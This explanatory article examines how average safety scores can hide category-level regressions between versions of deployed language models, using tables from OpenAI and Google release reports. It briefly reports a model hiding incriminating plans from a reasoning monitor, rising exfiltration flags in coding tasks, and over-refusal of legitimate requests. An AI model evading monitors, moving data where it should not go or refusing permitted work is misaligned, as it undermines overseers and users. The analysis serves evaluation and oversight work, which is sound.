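# Per-slice safety regressions across versions of deployed language models

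## How an average safety score can hide a category that got worse

A per-slice safety regression happens when a new version of a deployed language model does worse than the version it replaced on one slice of the safety tests. It counts as a regression regardless of the overall score, which may well have risen. A slice is a subset of test cases that share a property. The property is usually a category of harm, such as self-harm or hate, but it can also be a language, an input type (images rather than text) or a kind of user. *Safe for Whom?* (2025), for example, gives separate safety scores for users at different levels of vulnerability.

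People outside the company mostly judge a release by its headline score, which is a single average or a summary claim that the new model is safer than the last. More detailed results, if the developer publishes them, appear in the system card (Google calls it a model card), a report on safety tests and safeguards released with the model. The scores depend on a grader, a person or another model that checks whether each response breaks the rules. OpenAI reports a metric called not_unsafe, the share of responses in which the grader finds no disallowed content (content that OpenAI's policies forbid), so a higher score is better.

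OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the new model scored higher than GPT-5.1 Instant on disallowed content on average, but lower on sexual content. The average also fell relative to GPT-5.2 Instant, the model's direct predecessor, so the mismatch appears only in the comparison with the older model. In a 2023 blog post, OpenAI had acknowledged that some tasks might get worse even though most metrics had improved, and it let customers stay on a fixed version for that reason. A developer later quoted the post on OpenAI's forum under the heading *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*.

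### How a deployed model changes

Users interact with a system made up of a model and many other components, and the developer can change any of them. The central component is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A snapshot is a dated, fixed version of a deployed model, and programmers using an API (the interface by which one program calls another) can often request one by name. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the weights behind a given model ID never change, and that an updated version gets a new ID.

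Other names point to a model that can change. According to OpenAI's *Chat Latest*, the API name chat-latest points to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the company introduced the name on May 28, 2026 and switched it to a new snapshot on June 24, August 6 and October 7. A program that calls chat-latest got a different model on each of those days, even if its code stayed the same. The practice is old for this field. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024) counted two updates to gpt-3.5-turbo by November 2023, and neither was visible to developers who used the model.

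Pinning a snapshot only delays a change of model, because developers retire old models. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialized variants such as the chat ones, unless it has to retire a model sooner for safety or compliance reasons. ChatGPT users have had less say. VentureBeat's *ChatGPT users dismayed as OpenAI pulls popular models GPT-4o, o3 and more* reports that when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, OpenAI made it the model behind all of ChatGPT and withdrew the older ones, then agreed to restore some for selected users.

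Then there is everything around the weights. Anthropic warns that the router that directs requests, the safety classifiers that filter them and the logic that picks each word can all change while the model ID stays the same. So can the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places ahead of the user's text. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes to its coding tool in the spring of 2026:

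- On March 4 the company lowered the default amount of reasoning.
- On March 26 it introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once sat idle for over an hour.
- On April 16 it added an instruction to the system prompt that capped the length of answers.

The changes harmed coding quality rather than safety, but a safety regression can be hidden the same way. Each change affected a different slice of traffic at a different time, so the complaints looked routine, and the company's own tests did not reproduce the problem at first. The length cap had shown no regression in several weeks of testing, and a 3% drop appeared only in a broader set of tests run after users had complained.

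A model can also get worse on one type of input. On September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded both models' image understanding. A test with only text prompts could not have detected the bug.

The predecessor's scores can also change. In the GPT-5.3 Instant card, OpenAI compared the model with the latest versions of earlier models, and it notes that their scores may differ from the ones it published when those models came out.

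### The arithmetic

Suppose a test has several slices. Slice k makes up a share w_k of all the test cases, and the model handles a share s_k of that slice safely. The overall score is the weighted average

$$S = \sum_k w_k s_k, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1.$$

If both versions take the same test, the weights stay put, and the change in the overall score is

$$\Delta S = \sum_k w_k \, \Delta s_k.$$

A large gain on a heavy slice can therefore cover a loss on a light one. Take an invented test with 900 ordinary prompts and 100 prompts about self-harm. The new version goes from 90% to 94% safe on the ordinary prompts and from 92% to 84% on the self-harm prompts. The total moves from 902 safe responses to 930, or from 90.2% to 93.0%:

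$$0.9 \times 4 + 0.1 \times (-8) = 3.6 - 0.8 = +2.8 \text{ points}.$$

Unsafe answers on self-harm have doubled, from 8 to 16, yet the average safety score has risen by nearly three points. The self-harm score would have to fall to 56% to cancel out the gain on the ordinary prompts.

In the example above, the weights are fixed, one of the two slices got worse, and the other was bigger. This differs from Simpson's paradox, in which every part moves one way and the total moves the other. Simpson's paradox requires the weights to shift between the two measurements, for instance because the second test contains more easy prompts.

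The average also depends on how someone chose to weight the slices. If the two slices count equally, as a reader might assume from a table of categories, the same results average 91% for the old version and 89% for the new one, so by this average the update made the model less safe. Neither weighting is the correct one. Weighting by prompt gives more influence to the categories with the most prompts in the test, and weighting by category depends on how the test's builders divided the categories. The weights also may not match real use. The disallowed-content scores in the GPT-5.3 Instant card are based on OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, a set of test conversations that come from real use, but OpenAI picked them for difficulty and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

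Tests of models at a single point in time suggest how much an average can hide. In *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025), the mean score across 20 models and ten domains was 73.2%, but twelve models scored 100% in at least one domain. Model averages ranged from 52.4% to 86.2%, but no two models differed significantly after a correction for multiple comparisons, presumably because each model's own results varied so much. *HelpBench* (2026), a test of advice on privacy, safety and security, shows the same thing for individual responses. GPT 5.0 had the highest score, 87%, but 156 of its 2,250 responses scored under 65%.

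### Broken cases inside a steady score

The same cancellation happens inside a slice. Imagine 100 prompts about hate speech on which both versions score exactly 90%. Lining up the two versions' results prompt by prompt might give this:

| | New version safe | New version unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version safe | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| Old version unsafe | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

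The six prompts at the top right are negative flips, which the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. The six at the bottom left are positive flips, where the reverse happened. The score changes by the number of positive flips minus the number of negative flips, divided by the total number of prompts, which here comes to zero. McNemar's test, a standard check on whether such a change is more than chance, uses only these two cells. In the self-harm slice above, the net loss of eight could mean that the new version failed eight more prompts and fixed none, or that it fixed all eight old failures and introduced sixteen new ones.

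Published negative flip rates use different denominators. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), an early source of the term, divides by all cases, which gives 6% in the table. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by only the cases the old model got right, which gives 6.7%. The gap between the two rates grows quickly as the old model's accuracy falls.

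The best measurements of how common flips are come from tests of ability rather than safety. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, put 900 questions to three successive OpenAI models, 50 times each. They counted a model as reliably worse on a question only if its chance of answering correctly fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was statistically significant. GPT-5.5 scored 7.3 points higher than GPT-5.4 on hard mathematics but was reliably worse on 6.0% of the problems. On a test of following instructions, it scored 1.9 points higher but was reliably worse on 8.3% of the prompts.

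Asking each question several times matters because a model can answer differently each time, so a single changed answer may be luck. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked each question ten times and found that a single-answer comparison missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed, while a quarter of the changes it did flag were noise. When he compared two small open models, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, gains and losses largely cancelled out. The overall score rose by 1.6 points, with 11.0% of questions reliably better and 10.3% reliably worse. Llama 3.1 improved in economics, law and psychology but got worse in physics.

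A model can change a lot even when its overall score rises only slightly. *MUSCLE* (2024) found more negative flips (cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong) when the two versions were close in overall performance.

Slices are worth watching because flips cluster. If they landed at random, they would be mostly a nuisance. Ma and colleagues had OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023 label online comments and discussions as toxic or harmless, and compared every pair of versions. They found that 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong, and that 87.9% of the updates that raised overall accuracy included some of these regressions. In a set of discussions from the programming site GitHub, 90% of the regressions fell on toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of the set. The researchers conclude that a test that fails whenever one prediction flips would fail constantly,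 that overall accuracy is too coarse to act on, and that the slice is a sensible unit in between. The models were classifying other people's text, so the study does not show that their own output became more harmful, but the argument for testing by slice doesn't depend on that.

### Three things called regression

People use "safety regression" for very different changes. A new version may produce more harmful output, refuse more harmless requests, or follow a policy that its developer deliberately changed. The main subject here is harmful output, and the other two matter mainly because they can look like harmful output in a safety score.

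A model that declined every request would score 100% on not_unsafe, so needless refusals never lower a model's score on that metric and can even raise it. The opposite mistake is to count every answer as harmful. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) tracks four generations of Google's open Gemma models by attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts that get a harmful answer. The paper's first version counted every non-refusal as a successful attack, while a later version also requires the answer to be harmful. The generations ranked in the same order under both definitions, but the rates were lower under the later one because a model can go along with a hostile prompt without writing anything dangerous.

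Developers are also trying to reduce needless refusals. OpenAI lists fewer "unnecessary dead ends" among the improvements in GPT-5.3 Instant, which also scored worse on sexual content. OpenAI does not connect the two changes, and the system card gives no evidence for or against a link.

A policy change changes what counts as a safety failure. OpenAI, for example, revises its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. After a revision, a grader that still applies the old rules may fail a new model for doing what the developer now wants, and a grader that applies the new rules may fail the old model for behavior that nobody objected to at the time. An outsider can reasonably think the new policy is worse than the old one, but a falling score does not settle that question.

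### What each kind of evidence can see

Developers are best placed to evaluate a new version because they can test it before anyone else has it, apply their own policy in detail, and compare offline evaluations (a fixed or simulated set of conversations) with online measurements (estimates from live traffic). But they also decide which categories to publish in their release reports. GPT-5.3 Instant did worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on self-harm offline, while OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable self-harm responses online and said it would look into the discrepancy. Either result could be misleading, because the offline set is deliberately difficult and rare failures in live traffic can be hard to detect among ordinary conversations.

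Outside testers can pick their own slices and send the same prompts to successive snapshots, as long as the old ones are still running, but they usually can't see how often real users send similar prompts. They also need to test more than two versions. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) measured the gap between how well models' code works and how secure it is. For Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot models, the gap widened in the middle of the series and had narrowed again by the newest version. Comparing only the first and last versions would have shown just the narrowing.

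Failures found after release can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, as the Claude Code complaints did. They show that something broke but rarely how often, because they come without a total number of uses to compare against. Controlled experiments are the best evidence on causes because the researcher changes only one thing. They usually need a model small and open enough to retrain, and a cause demonstrated in such a model is only a candidate explanation for what happened in a commercial release.

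## What OpenAI's release reports show, category by category

OpenAI has published safety scores by category for a series of ChatGPT models, from GPT-5.1 in November 2025 to the GPT-6 family in September 2026, and it usually prints the older models' scores next to the new ones. Nearly every release scored lower than its predecessor in at least one category. OpenAI considers only some of those drops statistically significant, and it leaves a few out of its written summaries.

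Scores can be compared fairly only within one system card, because OpenAI's policies, graders and test conversations change between cards. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.656 on nonviolent illicit behavior when OpenAI tested it for the GPT-5.3 Instant card in March 2026. Two months later, it scored 0.907 in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), an apparent gain of 25 points without a new release of the model.

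For most of this period, ChatGPT's models came in two lines. Instant models answer everyday chats quickly, and Thinking models reason at length before answering.

### How OpenAI tests each category

OpenAI used to publish results on a standard set of forbidden requests. According to the GPT-5 system card, its recent models were close to perfect on that set, so the results no longer showed small changes in safety. OpenAI replaced the set with the Production Benchmarks, which it built around cases that its existing models were handling badly. The grader judges only the model's final response. Since the May 2026 card, OpenAI has specified that it runs these tests on the model alone, without the filters used in ChatGPT.

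Building a test from older models' failures probably gives a new model an advantage. Some of those failures happened by chance, so a new model that is no safer will still pass a few of the tests. A higher score should therefore be treated with some caution as evidence of improvement, while a drop is, if anything, stronger evidence of a regression.

Before launching GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI added a second kind of test for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The older tests use a fixed conversation in which the model writes only the last reply. In the newer ones, a simulated user keeps responding to the model, so a long conversation can go wrong gradually. The grader checks every reply, so not_unsafe becomes the share of the assistant's messages that comply with policy.

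The simulated tests are more realistic, but their scores are harder to interpret. If one reply in a conversation of twenty is dangerous, the other nineteen still count as good. Each version's replies also affect the prompts that follow, so two versions soon face different prompts, and their replies can't be matched one by one to count negative flips.

### GPT-5.1, November 2025

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) covers one new Instant model and one new Thinking model. Higher scores are better here and in the tables below.

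| Category | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5 Instant (October 3) | GPT-5.1 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit, nonviolent | 0.865 | 0.860 | 0.807 | 0.853 |
| Illicit, violent | 0.954 | 0.934 | 0.862 | 0.918 |
| Personal data | 0.966 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Harassment | 0.815 | 0.747 | 0.745 | 0.836 |
| Hate | 0.883 | 0.839 | 0.806 | 0.897 |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.989 |
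| Violence | 0.946 | 0.930 | 0.953 | 0.938 |
| Sexual | 0.906 | 0.895 | 0.951 | 0.917 |
| Sexual/minors | 0.953 | 0.901 | 0.961 | 0.957 |
| Self-harm, intent | 0.959 | 0.958 | 0.893 | 0.909 |
| Self-harm, instructions | 0.979 | 0.950 | 0.943 | 0.950 |
| Mental health | 0.466 | 0.684 | 0.944 | 0.883 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.812 | 0.785 | 0.986 | 0.945 |

OpenAI concluded that both models were about as safe overall as their predecessors. The average for GPT-5.1 Thinking supports this, as the unweighted mean of the thirteen categories went from 0.885 to 0.883. But ten of the thirteen scores fell. The increase in the mental health score, which covers signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, alone offset about four fifths of the combined losses. OpenAI had added the mental health and emotional reliance categories only after GPT-5's launch.

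The card reports "light regressions" for GPT-5.1 Thinking on harassment, hate and disallowed sexual content. The score for sexual content involving minors fell further than the score for hate, but it isn't clear whether OpenAI meant to include it among these regressions. On a separate test that combines text with images, the self-harm score fell from 0.976 to 0.936, so the failure rate rose from 2.4% to 6.4%. The text-only score for self-harm intent hardly changed. OpenAI acknowledged the image regression and said it was working on it.

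GPT-5.1 Instant improved and regressed in different categories. For its jailbreak test, OpenAI takes a forbidden request, adds a known trick for getting around refusals, and grades the answer as usual. The model's score on this test rose from 0.850 to 0.976. But its failure rate on the mental health conversations rose from 5.6% to 11.7%, and it also did worse on emotional reliance.

Those comparisons are with the October 3 version of GPT-5 Instant. OpenAI also published scores for the August 15 version, which scored only 0.251 on mental health. GPT-5.1 Instant did better than the August version in every category, so a reader who saw only that comparison would not know that anything had got worse since October.

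### GPT-5.3 Instant, March 2026

The GPT-5.3 Instant card is the clearest example of a summary that depends on how the scores are averaged. The scores are OpenAI's, and the two change columns and the bottom row are calculated from them.

| Category | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | Change since 5.1 | Change since 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behavior | 0.962 | 0.965 | 0.926 | −0.036 | −0.039 |
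| Nonviolent illicit behavior | 0.656 | 0.832 | 0.921 | +0.265 | +0.089 |
| Self-harm | 0.874 | 0.923 | 0.895 | +0.021 | −0.028 |
| Biology | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| Sexual content | 0.930 | 0.926 | 0.866 | −0.064 | −0.060 |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.981 | −0.019 | +0.002 |
| Hate | 0.959 | 0.851 | 0.868 | −0.091 | +0.017 |
| Graphic violence or injury | 0.889 | 0.852 | 0.781 | −0.108 | −0.071 |
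| Plain mean | 0.909 | 0.916 | 0.905 | −0.004 | −0.011 |

The table supports OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.3 Instant is below GPT-5.2 Instant on average. It does not support the claim that GPT-5.3 Instant is above GPT-5.1 Instant, at least when the categories are weighted equally, because the mean fell slightly. Five categories got worse and two got better, one of them (nonviolent illicit behavior) by a large amount.

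So the verdict depends on how much weight that one category carries. Give it a weight w and split the rest equally among the other seven, which fell by 0.042 on average. The overall change is then

$$\Delta S = 0.265\,w - 0.042\,(1 - w),$$

which is zero when w is about 0.14. Equal weighting gives each category 0.125, just under the line. If nonviolent illicit behavior made up a fifth of the test, GPT-5.3 Instant would come out 1.9 points ahead of GPT-5.1 Instant with exactly the same scores in every row.

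The card doesn't give the weights. OpenAI may also have included the three simulated-conversation scores, which appear in the same part of the card. With those included, the plain means are 0.899, 0.927 and 0.921 for the three models in order, and both of OpenAI's statements are true. Either explanation would make the claim accurate, but a reader can't tell which one applies, and five rows still fall either way. In the later retest, reported in the May card, GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.907 on nonviolent illicit behavior. GPT-5.3 Instant scored only two points higher there, and its plain mean was lower than GPT-5.1 Instant's (0.901 against 0.911).

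OpenAI explicitly reported regressions on sexual content relative to both older models, and on self-harm relative to GPT-5.2 Instant in both the fixed and the simulated tests. It described the drops in the scores for graphic violence and violent illicit behavior as having low statistical significance. The graphic violence score fell further than the sexual content score, so OpenAI presumably described them differently because the categories contain different numbers of conversations, which the card doesn't list.

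Hate is the category I'd expect most readers to miss, if they relied on the text.

OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.3 Instant was on par with or better than previous launches in the remaining categories, but its hate score was nine points below that of GPT-5.1 Instant. The score fell with GPT-5.2 Instant, and GPT-5.3 Instant recovered a little of the loss. Comparing GPT-5.3 Instant only with its immediate predecessor would therefore show a small improvement and hide the larger decline. OpenAI may have considered the gap too uncertain to count, as it said of the gaps in the two violence categories, but it did not say so for hate.

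In the simulated conversations, the score for self-harm fell from 0.920 to 0.911 and the score for mental health from 1.000 to 0.985, while the score for emotional reliance rose from 0.952 to 0.992. All three scores were well above GPT-5.1 Instant's.

The health results have the same problem one level further down. HealthBench consists of 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with its own grading criteria. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 54.1%, down 1.3 points from GPT-5.2 Instant. On HealthBench Consensus, a variant of the test, it lost only half a point (95.8% to 95.3%). OpenAI then broke the consensus criteria down by behavior:

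- Asking for important missing information improved by 4.4 points.
- Hedging where the uncertainty can't be resolved improved by 4.0 points.
- Accuracy where local healthcare conditions matter but remain unclear fell by 5.5 points.
- Emergency triage fell by 10.1 points, especially in judging when to ask for more context before referring someone.

A ten-point drop in emergency triage is much easier to notice than a half-point dip in a score above 95%. The answers were about the same length as before, so brevity doesn't explain the triage drop. OpenAI gives only total health scores for GPT-5.5 Instant and the August 2026 models, so readers can't tell whether triage recovered.

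### GPT-5.5 Instant and its repairs

There was no GPT-5.4 Instant, so the May card compares GPT-5.5 Instant with GPT-5.3 Instant. It marks statistically significant changes, using McNemar's test on the paired results. Scores fell in six of the eight categories, and the unweighted mean fell from 0.901 to 0.857. Only two drops were significant: gore (0.867 to 0.703) and sexual content (0.857 to 0.806). OpenAI defines gore narrowly as graphic or gratuitously gory content, and counts help with actual violence under violent illicit behavior.

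Comparing a model only with its predecessor can miss a slow decline. In the same card, the score for sexual content involving minors fell from 0.924 for GPT-5.1 Instant to 0.908, 0.845 and then 0.810 for GPT-5.5 Instant. The last drop was not statistically significant, so OpenAI described the new model as comparable to the previous one in this category. But the new model's score was 11 points below that of the model from six months earlier, and the card includes no test of that longer comparison.

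OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May and again in June. The results appear in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the models that replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT in August. The last three rows show results from the simulated conversations.

| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | Change since June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
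| Violent illicit behavior | 0.901 | 0.913 | 0.959 | 0.967 | 0.959 | −0.008 |
| Nonviolent illicit behavior | 0.934 | 0.957 | 0.984 | 0.987 | 0.997 | +0.010 |
| Extremism | 0.943 | 0.925 | 0.943 | 0.943 | 0.906 | −0.037 |
| Hate | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.965 | 0.982 | +0.017 |
| Self-harm | 0.846 | 0.844 | 0.875 | 0.937 | 0.934 | −0.003 |
| Gore | 0.812 | 0.604 | 0.797 | 0.827 | 0.765 | −0.062 |
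| Sexual | 0.888 | 0.836 | 0.989 | 0.970 | 0.914 | −0.056 |
| Sexual/minors | 0.872 | 0.829 | 0.991 | 0.939 | 0.922 | −0.017 |
| Mental health (simulated) | 0.984 | 0.996 | 0.981 | 0.991 | 0.981 | −0.010 |
| Emotional reliance (simulated) | 0.987 | 0.965 | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.961 | −0.028 |
| Self-harm (simulated) | 0.816 | 0.839 | 0.852 | 0.967 | 0.901 | −0.066 |

The May update reversed most of the declines. The gore score returned almost to its GPT-5.3 Instant level, and the scores for both sexual categories rose well above theirs. The June update reversed most of the decline on self-harm, raising the simulated score from 0.852 to 0.967. Scores for hate and for sexual content involving minors fell at the same time, though the card includes no significance tests for those declines.

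GPT-5.6 Sol then lost some of these gains. OpenAI found that it scored significantly lower than the June update on gore, sexual content and simulated self-harm conversations. In the self-harm conversations, the share of messages that broke policy tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%. The card also lists gore as an exception for GPT-5.6 Luna, the smaller model released with Sol, but Luna's gore score rose to 0.865. OpenAI's text doesn't mention that Luna's simulated self-harm score fell almost as far as Sol's, to 0.911.

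Sol did much better than GPT-5.5 Instant on health and factuality. It scored 54.0 on HealthBench Professional, a test of usefulness to clinicians, compared with 38.4 for GPT-5.5 Instant, and its rate of factual errors was roughly 60% lower. For disallowed content, OpenAI instead compared Sol with the June update. Compared with the original GPT-5.5 Instant, Sol improved in six of the eight disallowed-content categories, including gore and sexual content. The June update is the fairer baseline for safety because people were using it when Sol launched.

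The August card also introduced separate tests for users under 18, with stricter standards. On these, Sol's gore score rose from 0.832 to 0.872, while its score on the general gore test fell. The rise may well be chance, since OpenAI found no significant differences on the under-18 tests, even for eating disorders, where the score rose from 0.635 to 0.808. Still, a single gore score for all users would have hidden any difference between the two groups.

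### The Thinking models

Gore had already been a problem a month earlier in the other line of models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) compares three sizes of GPT-5.6 with the earlier Thinking models. The July and August versions of Sol and Luna are different models with the same names, and OpenAI tells them apart by month.

| Model | Gore | Mental health (simulated) | Emotional reliance (simulated) | Self-harm (simulated) |
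|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.800 | 0.753 | 0.857 | 0.904 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.877 | 0.975 | 0.953 | 0.955 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.831 | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.977 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.800 | 0.820 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.708 | 0.991 | 0.953 | 0.856 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.600 | 0.985 | 0.976 | 0.947 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.585 | 0.989 | 0.957 | 0.905 |

OpenAI judged the GPT-5.6 models similar to earlier Thinking models in every disallowed-content category except gore. Luna, the smallest, failed 41.5% of the gore conversations, about twice GPT-5.5's rate. Scores in the other categories mostly changed little, and the score for sexual content involving minors improved from 0.938 to between 0.973 and 0.974.

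When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking, it reported that the model beat all previous models on the simulated conversations, which cover mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. GPT-5.5 then did worse in all three categories. GPT-5.6 Sol fully recovered on mental health and partly on emotional reliance, but its self-harm score was even lower than GPT-5.5's. OpenAI published these numbers in July without assessing them.

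### The GPT-6 models, September 2026

In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI renamed its metric the safe completion rate, which covers the model's actions as well as its words. It reported that Astra, its new flagship, matched or beat GPT-5.6 Sol throughout the category tests. With images, Astra scored lower on hate, but the difference was not statistically significant. Two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, followed on September 22, and OpenAI called both comparable to their GPT-5.6 counterparts. GPT-6 Sol did worse on extremism and GPT-6 Luna did worse on sexual content involving minors, but neither decline was statistically significant.

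Other parts of the card show clearer regressions. On a cybersecurity test based on real chats, GPT-6 Sol scored 0.957, down from 0.983 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Luna scored 0.951, down from 0.986 for its predecessor, so its failure rate more than tripled. Astra scored 0.970, also below GPT-5.6 Sol. Scores hardly changed in simulated environments where the models act as agents, so an average over the cybersecurity tests would have hidden most of the drop in ordinary chat.

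GPT-6 Sol also fell from 57.0 to 53.2 on HealthBench, plausibly because its answers were about 45% shorter and so covered fewer of the details that graders look for. OpenAI adjusts the scores for length, but it had not calibrated the adjustment on answers that short. This regression is therefore harder to interpret than the one in GPT-5.3 Instant, whose answers stayed the same length.

OpenAI also replayed 50,319 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Sol and had a monitor flag misbehavior. Minor flags fell from 19.67% of tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol to 14.80% with GPT-6 Sol, but flags for exfiltration (moving data where it shouldn't go) increased.

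The biggest improvements came on jailbreaks. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 5.8% of the fixed attacks aimed at high-risk biology, and Astra resisted 97.3%. OpenAI points out that part of this gap exists because attacker models designed the prompts to break earlier GPT models. Half of the attacks came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in training, which makes the result more convincing. OpenAI cautions that some of GPT-6 Luna's higher scores may come from refusing more requests in general, including legitimate ones.

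OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists one regression, reduced monitorability, among its seven main points about Astra. Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating plans in its written reasoning, which makes the model harder for a monitor to catch. OpenAI also reports better overall alignment, and says the evidence for reduced monitorability comes largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring.

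### OpenAI's replies

OpenAI's most general response to the falling scores is its standing warning that hard test cases are not typical traffic. The warning is correct, and a gore score of 0.604 does not imply a 40% failure rate in ChatGPT. But both versions were tested on the same hard cases, so the drop is still evidence about how they handle such cases.

To estimate how often GPT-5.6 Sol would violate policy in ordinary traffic, OpenAI took past conversations with GPT-5.5, from users who allow this use of their data, and had Sol write a new final reply to each. An automated grader then labelled the replies. OpenAI forecast that the overall violation rate would stay about the same, with two significant changes. Disallowed sexual content would rise 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and disallowed mental health responses would fall by roughly 40%. OpenAI considered the absolute rates low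 enough to meet its safety bar.

The hard test showed a regression in a different category. Sol did worse on gore and marginally better on sexual content, while the traffic forecast showed no significant change in gore, so neither test could have replaced the other. In *GPT-5.6*, the commentator thezvi welcomes the move toward real traffic and doesn't mind gore that a user asked for. But he treats the score as a "canary" because a failure to control gore makes him wonder what else is going wrong.

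OpenAI's second answer is that other safeguards catch what the model lets through. It applies an additional filter for sexual content in ChatGPT, and further restricts sexual content and gore for users it believes may be under 18. These safeguards could well make the model's regression harmless in practice, but the category scores don't show whether they do, because OpenAI tests the model without them. It also doesn't publish comparable before-and-after scores for the whole system. OpenAI describes the sexual content filter as a ChatGPT safeguard, so developers who call a model directly can't assume it protects their users.

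OpenAI reports that it saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tested the new models on live traffic. It reported this for self-harm in March, and for self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance in May and August. In the GPT-5.1 card, OpenAI had warned that such measurements have wide error bars, because bad responses are very rare and the A/B tests are fairly small. OpenAI gave no live results for gore or sexual content, the two categories with significant drops in both May and August.

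## Google's and Anthropic's release reports, and results by language

Google's model cards contain no absolute scores for content safety. They report how much each result changed from an earlier Gemini model, and they divide the results by type of prompt rather than by category of harm. One line covers prompts in several languages, which OpenAI's category tables leave out. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), the card for a model released in September 2026, reports that the model broke Google's policies slightly less often than its predecessor on the text test, but 5.4 percentage points more often on the multilingual test.

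### How to read a Gemini model card

The recent cards have five lines, all based on automated grading:

- Text to text safety measures how often the model's answers to written prompts violate policy.
- Multilingual safety does the same across multiple languages.
- Image to text safety covers written answers to prompts that include images.
- Tone measures how neutral the model sounds, mainly when it refuses.
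- Unjustified refusals measures how often the model turns down borderline prompts that it could have answered safely.

Google doesn't say what language the text test is in. The test is presumably mostly in English, since Google describes the multilingual result as performance in "non-English languages".

The three safety lines pool all of Google's content policies, which cover child sexual abuse material, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, sexually explicit content and medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus. A rise in hateful answers could therefore cancel out a fall in dangerous ones, and neither change would appear in the card.

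In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025), a positive number on a safety line means more violations, the opposite of what an increase means in OpenAI's not_unsafe metric. The changes are in percentage points, so a rise from 10% to 15% is reported as +5.

A reader can't tell from a +5 whether violations doubled from 5% to 10% or crept up from 40% to 45%. But since a rate can't be negative, each change does put a floor under one of the two rates:

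$$r_{\text{new}} \ge \Delta \ \text{ if } \Delta > 0, \qquad r_{\text{old}} \ge -\Delta \ \text{ if } \Delta < 0.$$

The grader must have marked at least 5.4% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's responses on the multilingual test as failures. This figure can't be used to estimate how often the model breaks policy in ordinary use, because Google doesn't describe how hard the prompts are.

### Gemini 2.5

The Flash models are Google's faster, cheaper line, and Flash-Lite is cheaper still. Google released Gemini 2.5 Flash as a preview in April 2025 and made it generally available by late June. The table compares both versions with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The Flash-Lite figures come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025). Developers can turn Flash-Lite's thinking on or off. All changes are in percentage points.

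| Test | 2.5 Flash, April preview | 2.5 Flash, general release | 2.5 Flash-Lite, thinking off | 2.5 Flash-Lite, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text safety (lower is better) | +4.1 | +8.7 | +1.2 | +3.7 |
| Multilingual safety (lower is better) | −0.49 | +1.55 | +1.7 | +1.1 |
| Image safety (lower is better) | +9.6 | +12.9 | −0.4 | −5.6 |
| Tone (higher is better) | +10.1 | +12.7 | +6.2 | +9.9 |
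| Instruction following (higher is better) | +30.1 | +33.5 | +29.7 | +32.0 |

The preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash had higher text and image violation rates than Gemini 2.0 Flash. By the general release two months later, the text rate had risen by another 4.6 points and the image rate by another 3.3. The multilingual result went from a small improvement on Gemini 2.0 Flash to a small regression. One model card compares both versions with the same baseline, so this comparison is fairer than most between Gemini models.

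The multilingual change also suggests that ability is an unreliable stand-in for safety. Multilingual violations rose by two points between the preview and the general release, even though both scored 88.4% on Global MMLU (Lite), a test of knowledge in many languages. That score was five points above Gemini 2.0 Flash's.

Google explained that it had worked on instruction following, and that the new models were more willing to engage with prompts that earlier ones "may have incorrectly refused". This fits the table, where instruction following rose by about 30 points in every column. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Flash-Lite's image results improved even though it also followed instructions much better.

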